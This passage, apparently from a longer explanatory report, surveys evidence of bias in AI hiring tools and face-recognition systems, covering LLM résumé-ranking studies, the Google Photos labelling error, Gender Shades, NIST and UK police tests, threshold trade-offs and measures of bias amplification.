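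v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u. The change brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1, and it lowered the four open models' scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Making the change requires access to a model's internals, which an employer who rents a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

These results also limit what we can conclude from Gao and colleagues' reassuring figures for GPT-5.4-mini, because their prompts included the firm's name and the location but no information about the firm's culture or how selective it was.

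### Younger women and older men

Paired tests usually give both candidates the same age and experience, so they can't detect a model that makes different assumptions about men's and women's careers. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) looked for such assumptions. In nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women appeared younger than men across occupations and social roles, although US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work. Among celebrities on the film database IMDb, the gap averaged 6.5 years. The paper found the same skew in text. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, roles more strongly associated with men also tended to be more strongly associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87).

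In June 2024 the researchers had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, giving it only an occupation and a name. On average, the women it invented were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less relevant experience. ChatGPT then scored the résumés. Older applicants tended to score higher, and age helped men more than women, so older men scored highest. Among young applicants, women outscored men. Someone who tested ChatGPT with recent graduates could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about gender bias from someone who tested it with senior managers.

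Guilbeault and colleagues describe this as amplification. They show that ChatGPT reproduces a false picture of the workforce, but they did not measure the age gap in its training text, which OpenAI has not published. It is unknown whether ChatGPT enlarged, copied or reduced that gap.

### Text, adjustment or prompt?

The models Rozado tested chose women more often than men in all 70 professions, though the difference for carpenters was not significant. This fits poorly with the view that models mirror their data, because chatbots that simply reproduced old stereotypes would probably favour men for engineering and management.

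The training text clearly still matters, since ChatGPT's tendency to make women younger and the link with women's share of each profession both look like patterns from it. But the text contains more than one attitude to women at work. It includes arguments for hiring more of them, and Guilbeault and colleagues cite research showing that employers increasingly favour women. A defender of the mirror theory can always point to that part of the text, which makes the theory hard to refute but of little use for predicting what a model will do.

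Many researchers suspect the later adjustment. An's team suggests that developers' feedback and debiasing may have overcompensated. Gao and colleagues point to the timing of the reversal, and note that models that favour Black names also tend to favour women, which could mean that one adjustment caused both preferences. Wilson and Caliskan's results fit this account. They tested models that developers had tuned mainly for search, and these favoured White and male names. This evidence is not decisive, because developers also changed their training text between 2023 and 2024, and the search models performed a different task. Rozado does not settle on a cause.

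A better test would run the same résumés through one model before and after adjustment. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* calls on companies to give researchers the intermediate versions needed for this. It argues that adjustment hides bias without removing it, and cites a 2024 study in which models described African Americans positively when asked about them directly. The same models were more likely to assign speakers to lower-status jobs when a text was in African American English than when it had the same content in standard American English. Developers probably check names more often than dialect, which could explain why the two cues give opposite results. The paper also cites an experiment in which models developed biases about groups that were entirely new to them, which they could not have copied from the text. Its claim that many biases grow with each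 generation of models fits Gao and colleagues' hiring results less well.

Karvonen and Marks moved one model's gap by 9 points by changing the prompt, without changing the training text or the adjustment. The most plausible reading is that the text supplies the associations, the adjustment accounts for much of the tilt towards women and Black candidates, and the prompt determines how much of that tilt appears. Only the prompt's effect has been tested in a controlled experiment.

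### Recruiters who follow biased advice

Many employers use these systems to advise a person who makes the final choice. That protects applicants from the system's bias only if the person notices and corrects it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether 528 people in the United States would do so.

Participants saw five male candidates for a job and had four minutes to choose three. Four were about equally qualified, two White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, included to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who chose three qualified candidates therefore had to favour one group. The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves so they could control the bias. For moderate bias, they used rates from the models that Wilson and Caliskan had tested, and they also reversed those rates. The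 table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | Share that favoured White candidates | Chance that a participant favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

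Participants matched moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. But following the advice didn't require them to choose a worse candidate, because the qualified candidates were equally good, and a recommendation is a reasonable way to break a tie. Professional recruiters might behave differently when one candidate is clearly better. Researchers can seldom check this because access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" to get, according to senior author Aylin Caliskan in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

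Software can also shift people's views without recommending anyone. Guilbeault and colleagues had 459 Americans search Google, some for pictures of occupations and others, the comparison group, for unrelated things such as apples. Those who picked a picture of a woman for an occupation then estimated the average age of people in it as 1.75 years lower than the comparison group did, and those who picked a picture of a man estimated it as 0.64 years higher.

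Wilson and colleagues also tested a form of bias training by having some participants take a sorting test, which measures unconscious associations between race and status, before choosing candidates. These participants were up to 13% more likely to go against common stereotypes, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. Distrusting the AI did not reliably protect participants from its bias either. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the advice was severely biased against White candidates than when they had no advice.

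## Google Photos and errors on darker-skinned faces

Image software is easier to check than hiring software. People can disagree about whether an applicant deserved an interview, but whether a photograph shows two people is a matter of fact, so researchers can count the software's errors for each group. These counts have revealed wide gaps in error rates between lighter- and darker-skinned people in several kinds of product. They are weaker evidence about what causes the errors, and there is no count for the most famous error.

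### The "gorillas" label

In May 2015, Google released Photos, an app that automatically sorted users' pictures by the people, places and things in them. At the end of June, software developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had labelled photographs of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas", an old racist insult. He posted a screenshot on Twitter. Alciné (2025) writes in *Commercially Encoded Perspectives, Communally Decoded Intent* that he had to hide his friend's identity for two years afterwards.

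Google apologised, stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla and promised to fix the problem. Eight years later, The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reported a test of the app on 44 pictures. The app found cats and kangaroos, but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection included all of them. The only primates it recognised were lemurs. Apple's photo app had the same gap, which Apple declined to explain. A Google spokesman confirmed that the company had blocked the labels on purpose, because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

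Google has since added search based on its Gemini models to the app, so a test from 2023 can't establish whether the block still applies in late 2026. The block also doesn't show whether the underlying model still confuses people with apes. When the reporters used Google Lens, a separate tool that searches the web for similar pictures, on an image of a gorilla, it returned other photographs of gorillas but did not name the animal. Lens could evidently recognise a gorilla, but only Google could have tested whether it would ever have labelled a person as one.

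A former Google employee told the newspaper that the Nest home-security camera made a similar error some years after the first. The camera's software classifies people on the property as familiar or unfamiliar, and in internal tests it misidentified some Black people as animals. Google fixed the problem before customers had the product. This account comes from one unnamed person, but it fits two other former employees' statements that too few staff had tried the Photos labelling feature before its release.

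The Photos error was a failure of image labelling, in which software picks words for what a picture shows. Face identification is a different task, in which software compares a face with stored faces to find out whose it is. A product can do one well and the other badly, so the Google case is no evidence of how often police software picks out the wrong person.

### Two accounts of the cause

The two former employees said that Google had not put enough photographs of Black people in the training data, and that the model had therefore learned too little about darker-skinned faces and confused them with gorillas.

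Yonatan Zunger, who had been technical leader of Google's social products, including Photos, gave a different account in his 2017 essay *Asking the Right Questions About AI*. He wrote that the training data included people of all races and colours, and that the app had also labelled white people as dogs and seals. In his view, the system was making ordinary mistakes when it labelled people as animals, and one of those mistakes happened to match a racist insult.

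Neither side gave numbers, and both could be right. A collection with 97,000 photographs of white people and 3,000 of Black people, for example, would include more than one race but few Black faces. Zunger didn't report how often the app labeled white people as seals. If it did so much less often than it mislabeled Black people, his example would support the former employees. At the time of the incident, he told Alciné on Twitter that Google was working to improve recognition of dark-skinned faces, which suggests that he saw a weakness there too. Google's spokesman said in 2023 that the company had improved its technology partly by "diversifying our image datasets". The scarcity of Black faces in the training data probably contributed to the errors, though the evidence doesn't show how much.

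Zunger's account does explain something that a shortage of photographs of Black people doesn't. A standard loss function penalizes labelling a person "seal" and labelling a person "gorilla" equally, because the history that makes "gorilla" so much worse isn't in the pictures. More photographs of Black people would make both mistakes rarer, but the loss function would still weight them equally.

Engineers can add the missing weight themselves. Suppose a model gives a probability p that a picture shows a gorilla and 1 − p that it shows a person. If wrongly labelling a person does C times as much harm as failing to label a real gorilla, the app should show the label only when p is greater than C(1 − p), which means

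p > C / (C + 1)

If C is 9, the threshold is 0.9. If C is 9,999, the threshold is 0.9999. Few photographs of real gorillas would pass that, so the company loses little by removing the label. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported the removal for roughly these reasons. She told The New York Times that people rarely need to label a gorilla, and that with billions of users even a one-in-a-billion error will happen to somebody.

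### How scarcity raises a group's error rate

In the loan example, a low average error hid a 40% error rate among immigrants. Averaging also affects what a model learns. If a training set has 95,000 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 5,000 of darker-skinned people, a change to the model's weights might lower the loss by 0.01 on each picture in the larger group and raise it by 0.1 on each picture in the smaller one. This would subtract 950 from the total loss and add 500, so training would tend to make the change, even though it harms the smaller group ten times as much per picture as it helps the larger one. The total would rise only if the loss on each picture in the smaller group increased by more than 0.19.

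A large model may have enough capacity to avoid such trade-offs, but it still needs examples to learn from. Face-recognition software turns each face into an embedding, as Wilson and Caliskan's search models did with résumés. In one common method, training moves the embeddings of two pictures closer together if they show the same person and further apart if they show different people. The model learns to rely on whatever details separate the people in its data. For example, hair and eye colour distinguish many white Europeans, but are less useful for telling apart people who nearly all have black hair and brown eyes.

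Having few faces from one group has a compounding effect here because the model trains on pairs of faces. If the data covers 9,500 people from one group and 500 from another, the first group supplies about 45 million possible pairs of different people and the second about 125,000. The smaller group makes up 5% of the people but less than 0.3% of the same-group pairs. With so few pairs to learn from, the model is likely to place different members of that group too close together.

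In the last step, the software compares each similarity score with a threshold. Suppose that scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, centred on 0.1 for the larger group and 0.2 for the smaller one. If the software reports a match above 0.5, it will wrongly match about 1 in 32,000 pairs from the larger group and 1 in 740 from the smaller, a rate 43 times as high. The gap is this large because the false matches come from the upper tails of the curves, where a small shift in the curve greatly changes the share of pairs above the threshold.

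A false match is more likely when the software searches a database. If it compares a face with 1,000 strangers from the same group, the chance of at least one false match is about 3% for the larger group and 74% for the smaller. A threshold of 0.6 would reduce false matches to 1 in 3.5 million pairs for the larger group and 1 in 32,000 for the smaller, but the ratio between the two rates would rise to 110. People can therefore draw opposite conclusions about this change, depending on whether they compare ratios or numbers of errors.

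### Cameras and exposure

A camera can disadvantage darker-skinned people even if the training data is balanced. Many cameras set their exposure by the brightness of the whole scene, so a dark face in front of a bright wall comes out too dark. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255 and the shading on a light-skinned face ranges from 120 to 200. Under the same exposure, the shading on a face that reflects a quarter as much light ranges from 30 to 50. Its contours span 20 steps of brightness instead of 80, and the sensor's random noise hides more of them. Brightening the picture afterwards stretches the steps but doesn't bring back the detail.

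Hewlett-Packard gave a similar explanation in 2009, after a video showed one of its webcams following a white woman's face but not her Black colleague's. The company said its software relied on contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose, which a camera may not pick up in poor light. Zunger attributed the same fault to training data that contained only white faces. Better lighting would help with the first problem, and more varied training data with the second.

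The problem is older than digital cameras. Alciné points out that manufacturers developed photographic film around white skin, and quotes Earl Kage, a former research manager at Kodak, as saying that the company did not treat Black skin as a serious problem at the time. According to Alciné, the film improved because chocolate makers needed better pictures of their products. He uses this history to answer people who defended Google by saying it had collected pictures of diverse people. He argues that a collection can pass a company's own quality checks and still carry over old assumptions about whom the technology is for. Zunger also wrote that common standards for a good photograph still favour white faces.

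### *Gender Shades*

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the first widely known count of errors on darker-skinned faces in *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The software classifies faces as male or female, which is a different task from labelling objects or identifying people. The study included no Google product, though people sometimes cite it as a test of Google.

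Around 80% or more of the people in two of the main existing test collections had lighter skin, so the researchers assembled a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They classified the faces by skin type rather than race, because racial categories vary between countries and each covers a wide range of skin tones. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, and a dermatologist settled each rating. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker.

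In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*, which retested the same three companies. The last column of the table shows the companies' new results for darker-skinned women.

| Product | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
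| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The well-known figures of 34.7% and 0.8% are IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women and Face++'s for lighter-skinned men. These are the highest rates for each group, and no single product had both. The gap within IBM's product was slightly larger, at 34.4 percentage points. Random guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time, so two of the products had error rates for darker-skinned women that were closer to chance than to their error rates for men.

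Skin colour alone can't explain the pattern, because Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned ones. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues altered the skin tone in photographs and found that it did not drive the errors. Cropping out the hair didn't remove the gap either. Their evidence pointed to differences in the shape of lips, eyes and cheeks, and to models that associated make-up with women. Scarce data could still explain this, since a model trained mainly on white women would learn what white women tend to look like. But the findings make poor photographic exposure a less likely main cause of these errors.

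The follow-up also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, close to the earlier results for the other three companies. Publicity may have prompted the companies named in the first study to improve while their competitors did not. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better data, since Microsoft said in 2018 that it had expanded its training data and improved its classifier at the same time.

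### The NIST tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, tests face-recognition software on a far larger scale. In December 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka published its study of demographic effects, which covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. The study tested how well the algorithms recognised who a person was. According to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics*, NIST confirmed that some algorithms were much less accurate for women and darker-skinned people, and advised caution about drawing conclusions from earlier research such as Buolamwini's.

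When software compared two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others. In the application photographs, most algorithms had the highest false match rates for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and the lowest for people from Eastern Europe. In American mugshots, the rates were highest for Native Americans. Women had more false matches than men.

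Missed matches, in which the software fails to recognise two pictures of the same person, varied much less between groups than false matches did and were more sensitive to photo quality. In the poorer pictures from border crossings, the software missed more matches for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, but in American mugshots Black people had among the lowest rates of missed matches. Bad exposure could explain the border results, but it doesn't explain the false matches, which differed widely between groups even in good application photographs.

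The results for East Asian faces are the best clue to the role of training data. Most algorithms had high false match rates for East Asian people, but several from Chinese developers did not, so these faces are not inherently harder for software to tell apart. NIST suggested that this may be because Chinese companies train on more East Asian faces, but it didn't have the training data to check. Companies that sell mainly in China also test and adjust their products on Chinese customers, which could also explain the result.

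The gaps also depended heavily on the product. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, an analysis of the study by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, stresses that the most accurate technologies had "undetectable" differences between groups and says this casts doubt on claims of inherent bias. Those results are fair evidence that the gaps are avoidable, but they don't help people whose local police use an older or less accurate product.

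NIST continues to test new algorithms and publish results by sex, age and region of birth. Developers release new versions every year or two, so a gap in error rates in its 2019 study is weak evidence about a product on sale today, but customers do not always install the new versions.

### Searches of the British police database

British police were using an older product of this kind when the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested it for the Home Office, the interior ministry. The software, made by the German company Cognitec, compares a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs of people whom police have detained. Police make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated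 Cognitec software* reports that the version in use dated from 2020 and that NIST had measured improvement in later versions.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets. The laboratory searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and three ethnic groups. Because the groups were equal in size, a surplus of Black faces can't explain the results. In some searches, the database contained another picture of the volunteer. In 3,914 it did not, so anyone the software returned was a false positive.

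With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches where that person was in the database. But a system with no threshold also returns someone when the right person is absent, so the choice of threshold matters. The table shows the number of false positives per 1,000 searches for people who were not in the database, and the share of searches for people in the database that found the right person.

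| Threshold | Right person found | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.4 | 40 | 55 | 99 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 24 | 186 | 237 | 385 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 116 | 437 | 510 | 716 |

Newspapers reported the false positive rates at the 0.80 threshold, which were 0.04% for white, 4.0% for Asian and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was 9.9% for women but only 0.4% for men. At the strictest threshold, however, the software missed 17% of the Black men who were in the database, a higher share than for any other combination of sex and ethnic group.

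As in the invented example, raising the threshold reduced false positives for everyone but increased the ratio between groups. Black subjects had about 4 times as many false positives as white subjects at 0.70, 10 times as many at 0.75 and well over 100 times as many at 0.80. The last ratio is imprecise because the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04%, and a rate equals its standard error when one person accounts for all of a group's errors. A single extra false match for another white volunteer could have halved the ratio. The gap itself is clear at 0.70, where every group had many errors and the rate was 71.6% for Black women and 14.9% for white women.

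This kind of false positive harms someone in the database who looks similar and now appears as a possible suspect, rather than the person in the search picture. The software usually returns people of the same sex and ethnic group as the person in the picture, so errors in searches for Black women mostly affect other Black women.

Who is affected also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at 0.70 as if the search pictures had matched the mix of people police arrest. Black women made up about 1% of arrests in its figures but 9% of the wrong people at the top of the results. Asian men made up 7% of arrests and 27% of the wrong people, and white men made up 69% and 29%. White men were still the largest group among the wrong people because police search for so many of them.

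The laboratory tested only the software's output and did not examine how Cognitec had trained it, so the results measure the gaps but do not show whether scarce data caused them.

### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the results came out, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a report for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with possible matches from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a fall from 14,000 such searches to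 3,500.

The published figures don't show how many useful leads the police lost. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed only about 7% of the correct matches. If the same were true of pictures from real investigations, a fall of three-quarters in leads would mean that most of the lost leads were wrong. But the laboratory warned that scores vary with image quality, and a blurred picture from a security camera may score low even against the right person. If that happened often, the higher threshold would also have removed many correct matches.

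The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office states in its summary that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches, and in the laboratory's test that was true only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below. It also says the software is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". If the 99% figure comes from the published test, those circumstances include ordinary police searches.

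According to DESIblitz, the police chiefs' lead for the database said the decision to return to the old threshold "was not taken lightly" and protected the public from people who could cause harm. The lead also pointed to safeguards that require a trained operator and then an investigator to look at each possible match and seek other evidence before acting. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raises the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept the bias.

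Outside bodies complained that nobody had told them about the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. According to The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025), the elected commissioners who oversee local forces said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody was harmed, because people the police investigate and then drop may never learn that software suggested their names.

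In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported on how well the safeguards work. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and some investigators did not know that a match was a lead to check, not evidence. In a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on the results. A week earlier, the Home Office had announced new legislation and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, wrongful arrests resulting from such searches in the United States, where police have used them for years, have mostly involved non-white people.

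### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers, photographs and custody pictures in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025). Idemia's scores use a different scale. The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for the right person was 3,981, so any threshold between the two gave no false matches or missed matches for any group.

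The laboratory also tried lower thresholds, because a perfect score doesn't show how the algorithm behaves when it makes errors. The table compares the two products' false positive rates when their overall rates were roughly similar.

| Group | Cognitec, threshold 0.80 | Idemia, threshold 2,212 | Idemia, threshold 2,010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
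| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% | 9.1% |

With Idemia's algorithm, the error rate for Black subjects was less than twice the rate for white subjects, compared with more than 100 times for Cognitec's. Since the people and pictures were the same, the large gap in the first test must have come mainly from Cognitec's algorithm. Exposure or some property of the faces may have contributed, but neither made such a gap unavoidable. The improvement could be due to Idemia's training data, a better design or five more years of progress. The comparison doesn't show which, because neither company's training data is public.

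A Home Office spokesperson told the Guardian that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says only that some settings produce no significant differences between groups. At the threshold of 2,010, the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant, but with only 111 Black volunteers the test could easily have missed a real difference of that size. People over 41 had significantly fewer false positives. At a very strict threshold of 7,727, the algorithm found the right person for 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of white and 92.5% of Black subjects, and the advantage for Asian subjects was significant.

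The choice of threshold will matter for the new system too. The laboratory's photographs were generally clear and well composed, and it warned that the threshold may need adjusting for pictures of different quality. The inspectors found that some users of the current system were uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. If security-camera images give lower scores for the right person, police forces will again have a reason to ask for a lower threshold, and the false positives return below 3,052.

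## How training can enlarge a skew in the data

Amazon, Google and Cognitec have not published their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether their systems copied a skew in that data or enlarged it. Most research on bias amplification uses public collections of photographs instead. Researchers count how often a group appears with some activity in the data, then how often it does in a model's answers. The skew is often larger in the answers, even though training pushes a model to match its data.

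### Giving the likelier answer

Suppose 100 photographs each show one person cooking, 67 of them women and 33 men. The person's sex is unclear in 40% of the pictures of women and 40% of the pictures of men, perhaps because the cook has turned away from the camera. A model can correctly label the 60 clear pictures, about 40 of women and 20 of men. For the other 40, the only information it can use is that about two-thirds of the cooks are women. If it always gives the likelier answer, it labels all 40 as women, for a total of about 80 women and 20 men.

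As in the loan example, the rule that enlarges the skew is also the most accurate. It labels 87 of the 100 pictures correctly, and all 13 mistakes are men labelled as women. Labelling each unclear picture at random, with a 67% chance of "woman", would on average produce 67 "woman" labels, the same as in the data. But on average only 82 pictures would be labelled correctly, with about nine men and nine women mislabelled.

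If a share b of the cooks are women and a share u of the pictures are unclear, a model following the first rule labels a share b + u(1 − b) of the cooks as women. The amplification is u(1 − b), here 0.4 × 0.33, or about 13 percentage points. It disappears when every picture is clear, because a model that makes no mistakes cannot amplify the skew.

Most real pictures are only partly clear, and a stronger skew in the training data can override more of the visible evidence. With two women for every man in the training data, the model will still answer "woman" for a figure whose appearance favours "man" by 1.5 to 1. With nine women for every man, it will do so even when the appearance favours "man" by 5 to 1.

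### The cooking result

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known measurement of this effect. The researchers used two image collections, imSitu and MS-COCO. imSitu labels each picture with an activity and with who or what plays each part in it, and the researchers kept 212 activities that people perform. MS-COCO labels everyday objects, and the researchers worked out the person's sex from the captions. Their models predicted the sex and the activity or object together, so either could serve as a clue to the other.

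For an activity or object o and a sex g, the bias score is that sex's share of the pictures:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)]

Here c is the number of pictures in which the two appear together. Zhao and colleagues calculated the score once from the training labels and once from the model's answers on new pictures. For each activity, they subtracted the first score from the second for the sex that appeared in more than half of that activity's training pictures, then averaged the differences.

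Women appeared in 67% of the cooking pictures in the training data and 84% of those the model labelled as cooking. Men's share of "serving" fell from 40% in the data to 12% in the model's labels, and "tuning" went from 88% male to entirely male. In the invented example, a jump as large as the one for cooking would require about half the pictures to be unclear. That is plausible, because the model identified both the activity and a given participant correctly only about 24% of the time.

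On average, the majority's share rose by 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects. Among activities where one sex already had more than 70% of the pictures, the average rise was 7.2 points. But amplification occurred in only 46% of the activities and 66% of the objects.

The researchers corrected the model's answers without retraining it. They required each activity's sex ratio to stay within 5 percentage points of the ratio in the training data, so men had to make up between 28% and 38% of the cooks. A program labels the whole batch of pictures and counts the male cooks. If there are too few, it slightly raises the score for "man" in every cooking picture, relabels the batch and counts again, up to 100 times. The first answers to change are those where the scores for "man" and "woman" were close.

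On the test pictures, this cut the average amplification from 4.2 points to 2.5 for activities and from 4.0 to 2.1 for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. Men's share of the cooks rose only from 16% to 20%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the bias lies in the visual patterns the model has learned, which an equal adjustment to every picture cannot correct. The method also needs a large batch of pictures, because a sex ratio can't be calculated from a single photograph. It aims to match the 67% in the data, so it does not correct any unfairness in that figure.

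That figure may itself be inflated. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that most labels for sex in image collections record what an annotator perceived. An annotator who sees a blurred person at a stove may also choose the more likely answer, in which case some amplification happens before training begins.

### Which prediction is at fault

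Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed the MS-COCO predictions and found three faults in the 2017 measure.

The older measure of bias ignores how common each group is. Men make up about 71% of the people in the MS-COCO image collection but appear in only 56% of the pictures with an oven, so ovens are linked with women. The older measure compares 56% with 50% and therefore treats ovens as linked with men. The model's predictions lowered men's share of the oven pictures by 10 points, which strengthened the link with women, but the measure recorded this as a reduction in bias.

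The older measure also gives different scores to equal distortions. Suppose 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men are painting. One model makes 10 errors by reporting that no men are painting, and another makes 10 by reporting that all the women are. The measure scores the first model at 0.2, because women's share of the painters rises from 80% to 100%, and the second at 0.033, because their share rises only to 83%.

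Finally, the measure does not show which prediction went wrong. Men's share of the keyboard pictures rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. When a keyboard was present, the model predicted "man" 78% of the time instead of 70%. It did not report too many keyboards in pictures of men, since it reported them in 0.20% of those pictures, fewer than the true 0.32%. An engineer trying to correct the skew would therefore need to work on the gender prediction rather than the object detector.

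Wang and Russakovsky therefore measure the two directions separately. Let A stand for a group and T for a task, such as recognising a keyboard, and let a hat mark the model's prediction. For each pair, the change is

Δ = P(T̂ | A) − P(T | A), when the group influences the predicted task

Δ = P(Â | T) − P(A | T), when the task influences the predicted group

The overall measure is

BiasAmp = average over all pairs of [yΔ − (1 − y)Δ]

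where y is 1 if the group and the task occur together more often than chance would produce, and 0 otherwise. The y term counts a rise in an already high rate and a fall in an already low one as amplification. In the loan example, northerners' positive rate went from 60% to 100%, a change of +0.4, and southerners' went from 40% to 0%, a change of −0.4. Reversing the sign of the second and averaging gives 0.4. The cooking example runs in the other direction, from the activity to the person's sex. *DPA* (2024) proposes a newer measure that keeps the two directions and estimates each link by how well a second model can predict one thing from the other.

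An experiment by Wang and Russakovsky closely matches the logic of the unclear pictures. They trained models on MS-COCO with the people visible, partly hidden by visual noise, or completely masked. Amplification from objects to sex rose from 0.027 to 0.043 and then 0.049 as more of each person was hidden, because the models had to rely on the surroundings. Amplification from sex to objects fell slightly below zero. Among the object-to-sex figures, only the difference between fully visible and completely masked people is clearly larger than the variation between training runs.

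Much of the original effect also depended on the threshold for labeling a picture "man". The 2017 object model gave that label to 75.6% of the pictures, although men appeared in 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold until the two rates matched, and amplification on the older measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001, a larger drop than the batch correction had achieved. They had to use the older measure for this comparison, so its faults may hide some of the remaining amplification. Moving the threshold also works only if the model can rank the unclear pictures, which it can't do in the invented example because they all look alike.

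Small differences in amplification between models should be interpreted with caution, because two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can reach the same accuracy with noticeably different amplification. Yet Wang and Russakovsky checked 48 recent fairness papers and found that 25 reported a fairness result without any margin of error.

Low amplification does not prove that a system is fair. For COMPAS, a program that scores defendants, amplification by race was close to zero at almost every threshold, despite the large gap in false positive rates. The measure uses arrest records as the correct outcomes, so it does not detect bias in the records themselves.

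### What makes amplification stronger

Researchers cannot easily change how skewed a set of real photographs is, or how visible a person's sex is in them. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) therefore created artificial groups. They took standard collections of small pictures of clothes, animals and objects, sorted the categories at random into two classes, and trained models to tell the classes apart. They inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative, for example 20% of the first class and 80% of the second. Inversion is unrelated to what a picture shows, but with this split it predicts the class, much as the word "executed" predicted hiring in the résumé example.

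Amplification was zero when inversion was equally common in both classes. It grew with the skew until the skew was nearly total and there was little room left to enlarge it. Zhao and colleagues likewise found the most amplification in the most lopsided activities.

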